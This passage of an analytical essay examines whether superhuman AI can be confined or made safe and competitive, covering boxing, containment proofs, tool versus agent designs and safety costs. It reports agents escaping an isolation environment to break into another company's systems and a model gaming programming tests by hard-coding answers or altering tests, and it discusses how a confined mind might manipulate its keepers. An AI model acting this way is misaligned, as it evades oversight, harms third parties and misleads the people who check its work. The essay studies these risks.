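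In April 2023 the blogger titotal rejected the apple example. A few frames may show that the apple is accelerating, but countless laws of motion would fit them, and the differences between Einstein's theory and Newton's are far too small to see. Yudkowsky had claimed only that the machine would consider Einstein's theory, perhaps without favouring it, so part of the criticism does not apply to his claim. But to escape, a confined machine would need knowledge it could act on, and a list of possible theories is not enough.

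*That Alien Message* also specifies that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. The laws of physics hold everywhere, so a confined mind might infer some of them from almost any film. But it would learn nothing about a particular keeper's password or private worries from a film of an apple.

The philosopher Max More raised a related difficulty in Hanson's 1998 discussion. He argued that a very fast human-level mind would still need slower minds to cooperate with it, and would have to run experiments and wait for the results. More was explaining why he expected a "Surge" of progress instead of a Singularity, not discussing confinement, but his point supports both sides of the confinement question. Keepers can withhold help from a confined mind that depends on them, but that mind has every reason to become good at winning their help and may need to succeed only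 once.

### Confinement and usefulness

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that developers might first create AI systems inside simulated worlds and study them there. In a fully leakproof version, no information would pass from the simulation to the people outside, so nobody could observe the systems or benefit from them, and building them would be pointless. If people do observe the systems, information gets out, and a sufficiently clever system might use it to influence them.

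Keepers can still limit how much information the machine sends out. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow only about a million combinations. If the keepers decide in advance how they will respond to each answer, the machine can choose only among actions they have already considered. A thousand-word essay gives it far more options, and nobody could work out the consequences of every possible essay.

Narrow answers are usually less useful, but mathematical proofs are among the exceptions. A simple program can check a long proof, so people can rely on the theorem without trusting the mind that proved it. Vinge's argument is much stronger for advice about politics, business or unfamiliar machinery, because keepers can't fully check such advice before acting on it.

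Bostrom took a middle position in *Superintelligence*. He considered boxing, one way of limiting what an AI can do, useful only as a temporary aid while developers build and test a system. Human keepers are fallible, a tighter box makes the AI less useful, and an AI that understands its situation may behave well until somebody releases it. He argued that in the long run, an AI's makers would have to shape its goals.

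Vinge's thought experiment does not rule out temporary confinement, although he calls confinement "intrinsically impractical" without exception. Confining a slightly superhuman system for a month could be worthwhile if its keepers learn something that makes the next system safer.

### A proof about containment

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that nobody can guarantee containment of a superintelligence. They considered a program that would predict whether an AI would harm people, so that its keepers could stop it in time. Their proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish.

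No program can perfectly check whether other programs will cause harm, because such a checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. Given any program and input, someone could write a second program that runs the first on that input and does something harmful if and only if the first one finishes. Checking the second program for harm would then show whether the first one finishes.

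This proof rules out only a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program. A particular program may still be checkable, and engineers do prove useful facts about particular programs. Keepers could also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" and refuse to run the AI in those cases, though they would then reject some harmless systems, perhaps most of them.

The theorem doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence, since it applies to ordinary software too. People run ordinary software safely every day without a program that can check all software for harm. The theorem rules out one kind of guarantee, whereas Vinge claimed that a confined superhuman AI would find a way out in practice.

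### Present speeds and a failed test

Today's AI systems are much slower than Vinge's prisoner. A typical commercial language model writes roughly 75 words a second, about thirty times the speed of ordinary speech. Specialised chips can run some models ten or more times faster, but Vinge's figure is still thousands of times higher. Models read faster than they write and can read a long book in under a minute, while a person needs about seven hours. Developers can also run thousands of copies at once, which gets more work done per minute but does not give any one copy years to think between messages.

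The independent evaluator METR found that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test left an environment meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems. The agents did not need a million-fold advantage in speed, because the isolation was weaker than its builders had intended. The case is good evidence that developers confine their systems carelessly, perhaps especially when they are in a hurry to use them. It is weaker evidence for Vinge's claim that even the strictest isolation would fail against a superhuman mind, because stricter isolation might have held these agents.

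The keepers could also be AIs that think as fast as the prisoner. A guard running on the same hardware would have as much time to examine each message as the prisoner had to write it. Drexler had already suggested that AI systems could control other AI systems, and developers now use some models to monitor others. Fast guards would remove the prisoner's advantage in speed, but only if they did not side with the prisoner. Their makers would have to ensure that by some means other than confinement, or use further guards to watch the first ones.

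## Whether built-in rules or tool designs can be safe and competitive

Instead of guarding a superhuman machine from outside, its makers could put limits inside it. Vinge's example was Asimov's Laws.

### Asimov's Laws and the willing slave

Isaac Asimov first listed his Three Laws of Robotics in full in his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

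Taken literally, the First Law would forbid a robot surgeon from making an incision, so someone has to decide what counts as harm. *Asimov's Laws in 1942* objects more generally that laws are always ambiguous and need judges, and warns against "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

Vinge objected that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also exclude useful actions. Machines with looser rules would be capable but dangerous, and he expected competition to lead companies and governments to choose them.

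Vinge did not explain why safety rules would reduce a machine's ability so much, but some rules could. For example, a rule that a person must understand every plan before the machine carries it out would exclude all plans too complicated for people to follow, which probably include many of the best that a superhuman mind could offer. Some loss of ability is not enough to create Vinge's dilemma, however, because a safe machine could be less able and still sell. The dilemma holds only if any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it uncompetitive.

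Vinge nevertheless called the Asimov dream "a wonderful one". He imagined "a willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. He did not say what the slave would do with that time. He seems to have pictured a mind with its own purposes and rules that restrain them.

### The comparison with rabbits

Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge went further and claimed that people could no more use Good's ultraintelligent machine as a tool than rabbits, robins or chimpanzees can use people. This implies that nobody could have an obedient machine at all, whereas under the rules dilemma somebody could build one, but it would lose to its rivals.

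People are much cleverer than rabbits and don't work for them, but this is weak evidence about a machine whose makers choose what it wants. Rabbits did not design people; natural selection shaped human desires by favouring ancestors who survived and had children, whatever happened to the rabbits. The gap in intelligence explains why rabbits can't force people to serve them, but it doesn't explain why people have no wish to. Human parents are far more capable than their babies and spend years looking after them, because they evolved to want to.

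Vinge himself came to distrust this kind of reasoning. In a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies to his 1998 critics, he wrote that many people fear the future because "they reason by analogy with our human treatment of the dumb animals". He preferred to compare superhuman minds with bacteria, which exchange genes so freely that losers contribute to later solutions, and with business corporations, whose knowledge often outlives them. These comparisons make extinction seem less likely, but they are mostly about how superhuman minds would treat one another and give no reason to expect that such minds would work for people.

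### Goals in place of rules

In his 1998 comment on Vinge's concept, Bostrom disputed the assumption behind the rabbit comparison, that any sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" and adopt a worthier goal. If such a tendency exists at all, he argued, it belongs to human psychology. He thought a superintelligence would keep its makers' values, barring a mistake. Its sole purpose might even be to turn the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a machine.

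If Bostrom was right, the rules dilemma is weaker too. A machine that shares its makers' goals needs no rules to hold it back, so a competitor gains nothing by removing them. Competition could still do harm by rushing the makers into getting the goals wrong.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, turned this idea into a design programme. He dismissed Asimov's Laws as "a blatantly anthropomorphic literary device". He argued that a designer who forces a feature on an AI against the rest of its design also needs inhibitions to protect that feature, and further inhibitions to protect those. Every gain in ability then becomes a threat, and the designer begins to prefer stupid components. Yudkowsky called this the Adversarial Swamp. An engineer facing Vinge's dilemma might describe it similarly, but Yudkowsky's entry on the swamp does not mention Vinge.

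Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that benefits people because it wants to. He compared it to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but had no reason to, since that would have hurt people he cared about. Programmers could let such an AI rewrite its own code, because it would not want any change that made it harmful. Yudkowsky also did not expect it to resent its makers. Humans resent low status and sometimes overthrow their chiefs because they evolved in tribes where politics decided who got food and mates. A machine without that history would not have this instinct.

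This argument depends on how people build the machine. Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would design the mind, and held that complicated instincts don't appear in source code by themselves. Today's developers train language models on human writing, which is full of ambition, resentment and revolt, and a model may learn to imitate these without anyone designing them in. Vinge guessed in 1998 that the most powerful systems might soon be best described "in animal (or at least biological) terms". His comparison with animals is somewhat stronger for language models than for the machines Yudkowsky imagined.

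Bostrom and Yudkowsky later stressed how easily makers could get the goals wrong. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how somebody might build something like the park-bench machine by accident. In one example, an AI meant to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This idea seemed reassuring in 1998 because it meant that a clever machine would not naturally turn against its makers, but it also means that such a machine will not naturally abandon a bad goal.

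In 2001, Yudkowsky thought that most stories about misunderstood wishes were a distraction. People who decide to cross a street don't worry that they will pave it over instead, and he hoped to give an AI the same common sense. He and Soares are much less hopeful in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They argue that engineers cannot make AIs docile just by wanting them to be. Their example is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers or altering the tests. Neither the users nor Anthropic wanted this, but the training had rewarded cheating that went unnoticed. The failure was minor, but it shows that ordinary training can produce an AI that doesn't do what its makers intended.

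### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI without goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the organisation that later became MIRI for neglecting tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. An agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and carries it out, whereas a tool does the same calculation and explains the result to a person. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, because it is not instructed to maximise anything in the world.

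He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of rival teams. He replied that programmers that greedy would not take the time to use a theory of Friendly AI either, so the remedy was security measures to prevent the launch of unsafe agents. This is a fair answer to MIRI, because developers would need the same patience to use its theory. But it accepts Vinge's premise that competitors may prefer the dangerous design, and it relies on somebody being able to stop them.

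Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered that a tool sounds safe mainly because people describe it in plain English. The program needs some measure of a good explanation, and that measure can go wrong. If it rewards accurate predictions, a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease might be told that death is certain and then commit suicide, which would make the prediction true and end the disease at no cost. If the measure rewards good outcomes instead, the program may tell people falsehoods that lead them to act in ways that score well. People also can't always check the advice, since a chess program's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions.

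Yudkowsky also named Vinge and Asimov among the people who had thought about these problems without arriving at tool AI. But Vinge had considered and rejected a closely related idea, Drexler's proposal that people examine a superhuman machine's results before using them.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared four designs. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out one command and waits for the next, a sovereign pursues broad aims in the world without waiting for orders, and a tool has no goals. Bostrom thought oracles were the easiest to confine, but he doubted that a very capable tool would stay a tool. To solve hard problems, such a tool must search through a huge number of possible solutions, and a powerful enough search may find plans that its users never intended. He suggested that building an agent deliberately may be better than creating one by accident.

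*Tools want to become agents* describes a simpler route. Someone asks a tool for the best plan, given the money, energy and influence available. The tool is also a resource, perhaps the most valuable one, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. This resembles Vinge's locked house, where the prisoner escapes by giving helpful advice, except that the machine need not want to escape.

### Why agents might outcompete tools

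The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs would lose to agent AIs even if the tools were safe. The argument has the same form as Vinge's, though Branwen starts from Karnofsky and Bostrom. Branwen also quotes an older version of the argument, made in 1960 by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

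Branwen's economic argument is that human supervisors slow systems down. If a supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, no improvement in the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The better the software gets, the more its owner gains by removing the supervisor. People may also make the results worse. In 1993 Vinge suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers. For some years the human partners contributed a great deal, but from about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit increasingly decided such games.

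Branwen's second argument, about intelligence, is that a system that can act should learn more from the same resources, because it can also decide which data to collect, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. Since it can always refrain from acting when acting would not help, it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it learns when to do so.

The economic argument is strong for trading, where a delay of a second can be ruinous. It is much weaker where something else causes most of the delay. If testing a drug takes a year, a day of human review adds less than 0.3 per cent to the total time. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

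Developers have since moved toward agents, as Branwen predicted. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, AI companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their wide use is good evidence that buyers will give up a tool's safety advantage when an agent does more for them. It is weaker evidence that buyers prefer a dangerous agent to a safe one that works equally well.

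### Bounded services and Scientist AI

Drexler took up this distinction in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that AI could give superhuman results through a large collection of services, each with a limited task, a budget and a deadline. One service might design a chip, another might test the design, and others might build new services. Many of them could plan and act, so they would avoid the disadvantages of a pure tool, but none would need lasting aims of its own in the wider world. For example, a service that designs bridges would gain no obvious commercial advantage from having further aims, because its customers pay for a good bridge.

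This is a better answer to Vinge than the tool proposal, because it tries to separate usefulness from the most dangerous kind of independence. It does not stop anyone from using the services to build a unified agent. Drexler acknowledges that danger, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later statement that the importance of such concerns "is assumed, not debated". According to the same comment, people who know how to build a safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build an unsafe agent.

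The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a stricter separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that forms theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty, and neither would pursue goals in the world. The system could help with research, and it could also serve as a safeguard on an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

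Scientist AI does not have to outcompete agents if it serves as a guard, since a company could sell the two together. The owner would still have to choose how risky an action must be before the guard blocks it. A lower threshold stops more dangerous actions but also more useful ones, so Vinge's dilemma remains, and its severity depends on how well the guard can tell dangerous actions from useful ones.

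### What safety has cost so far

Researchers can measure how much ability present systems lose when they are made safer. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues did so in *Safety Tax* (2025), using s1.1-32B, an open model trained to reason at length. They trained it further to refuse harmful requests, using two different sets of examples. They then measured its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

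| Safety training | Accuracy on reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain, with longer reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| DirectRefusal, with short stock refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The safest version lost almost half its accuracy, which looks just like Vinge's dilemma. But the DirectRefusal examples contained hardly any reasoning, so they may have taught the model to stop reasoning as well as to refuse. The experiment shows that a crude method can greatly reduce accuracy, but not how much accuracy a better method would lose.

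*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, reports a much smaller penalty for safety. The researchers left the main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unchanged and added separate models to screen requests and answers. In a test, the screening cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get round the safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also made the model refuse another 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and needed 23.7 per cent more computing. A version Anthropic described in January 2026 cut the extra computing to about 1 per cent. Better engineering can therefore reduce the penalty, whereas Vinge wrote as if it were fixed.

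Some safety training makes a product more attractive. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small model trained to follow instructions over answers from GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger but had no such training. Buyers have a selfish reason to pay for a machine that does what they ask, because it is more useful to them.

In November 2026, Anthropic offered one model in two versions. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first among the models it compared that month, so the safeguards did not keep it from leading on general ability. They do make Fable less useful to specialists, or there would be no need for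 Mythos. We can't tell from this example which version an open market would favour, because Anthropic decides who may buy the less restricted one.

The safeguards on Fable mainly stop people from misusing the model, whereas Vinge wanted to know how much capability a machine with dangerous plans of its own would lose if it were restrained. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so comparing them can't answer that. The loss may also grow steeply once machines far exceed the people who check them. Current tests score a model on answers that people already know or can verify, so a rule against plans that nobody understands wouldn't lower its scores, however much the rule limited a superhuman machine.
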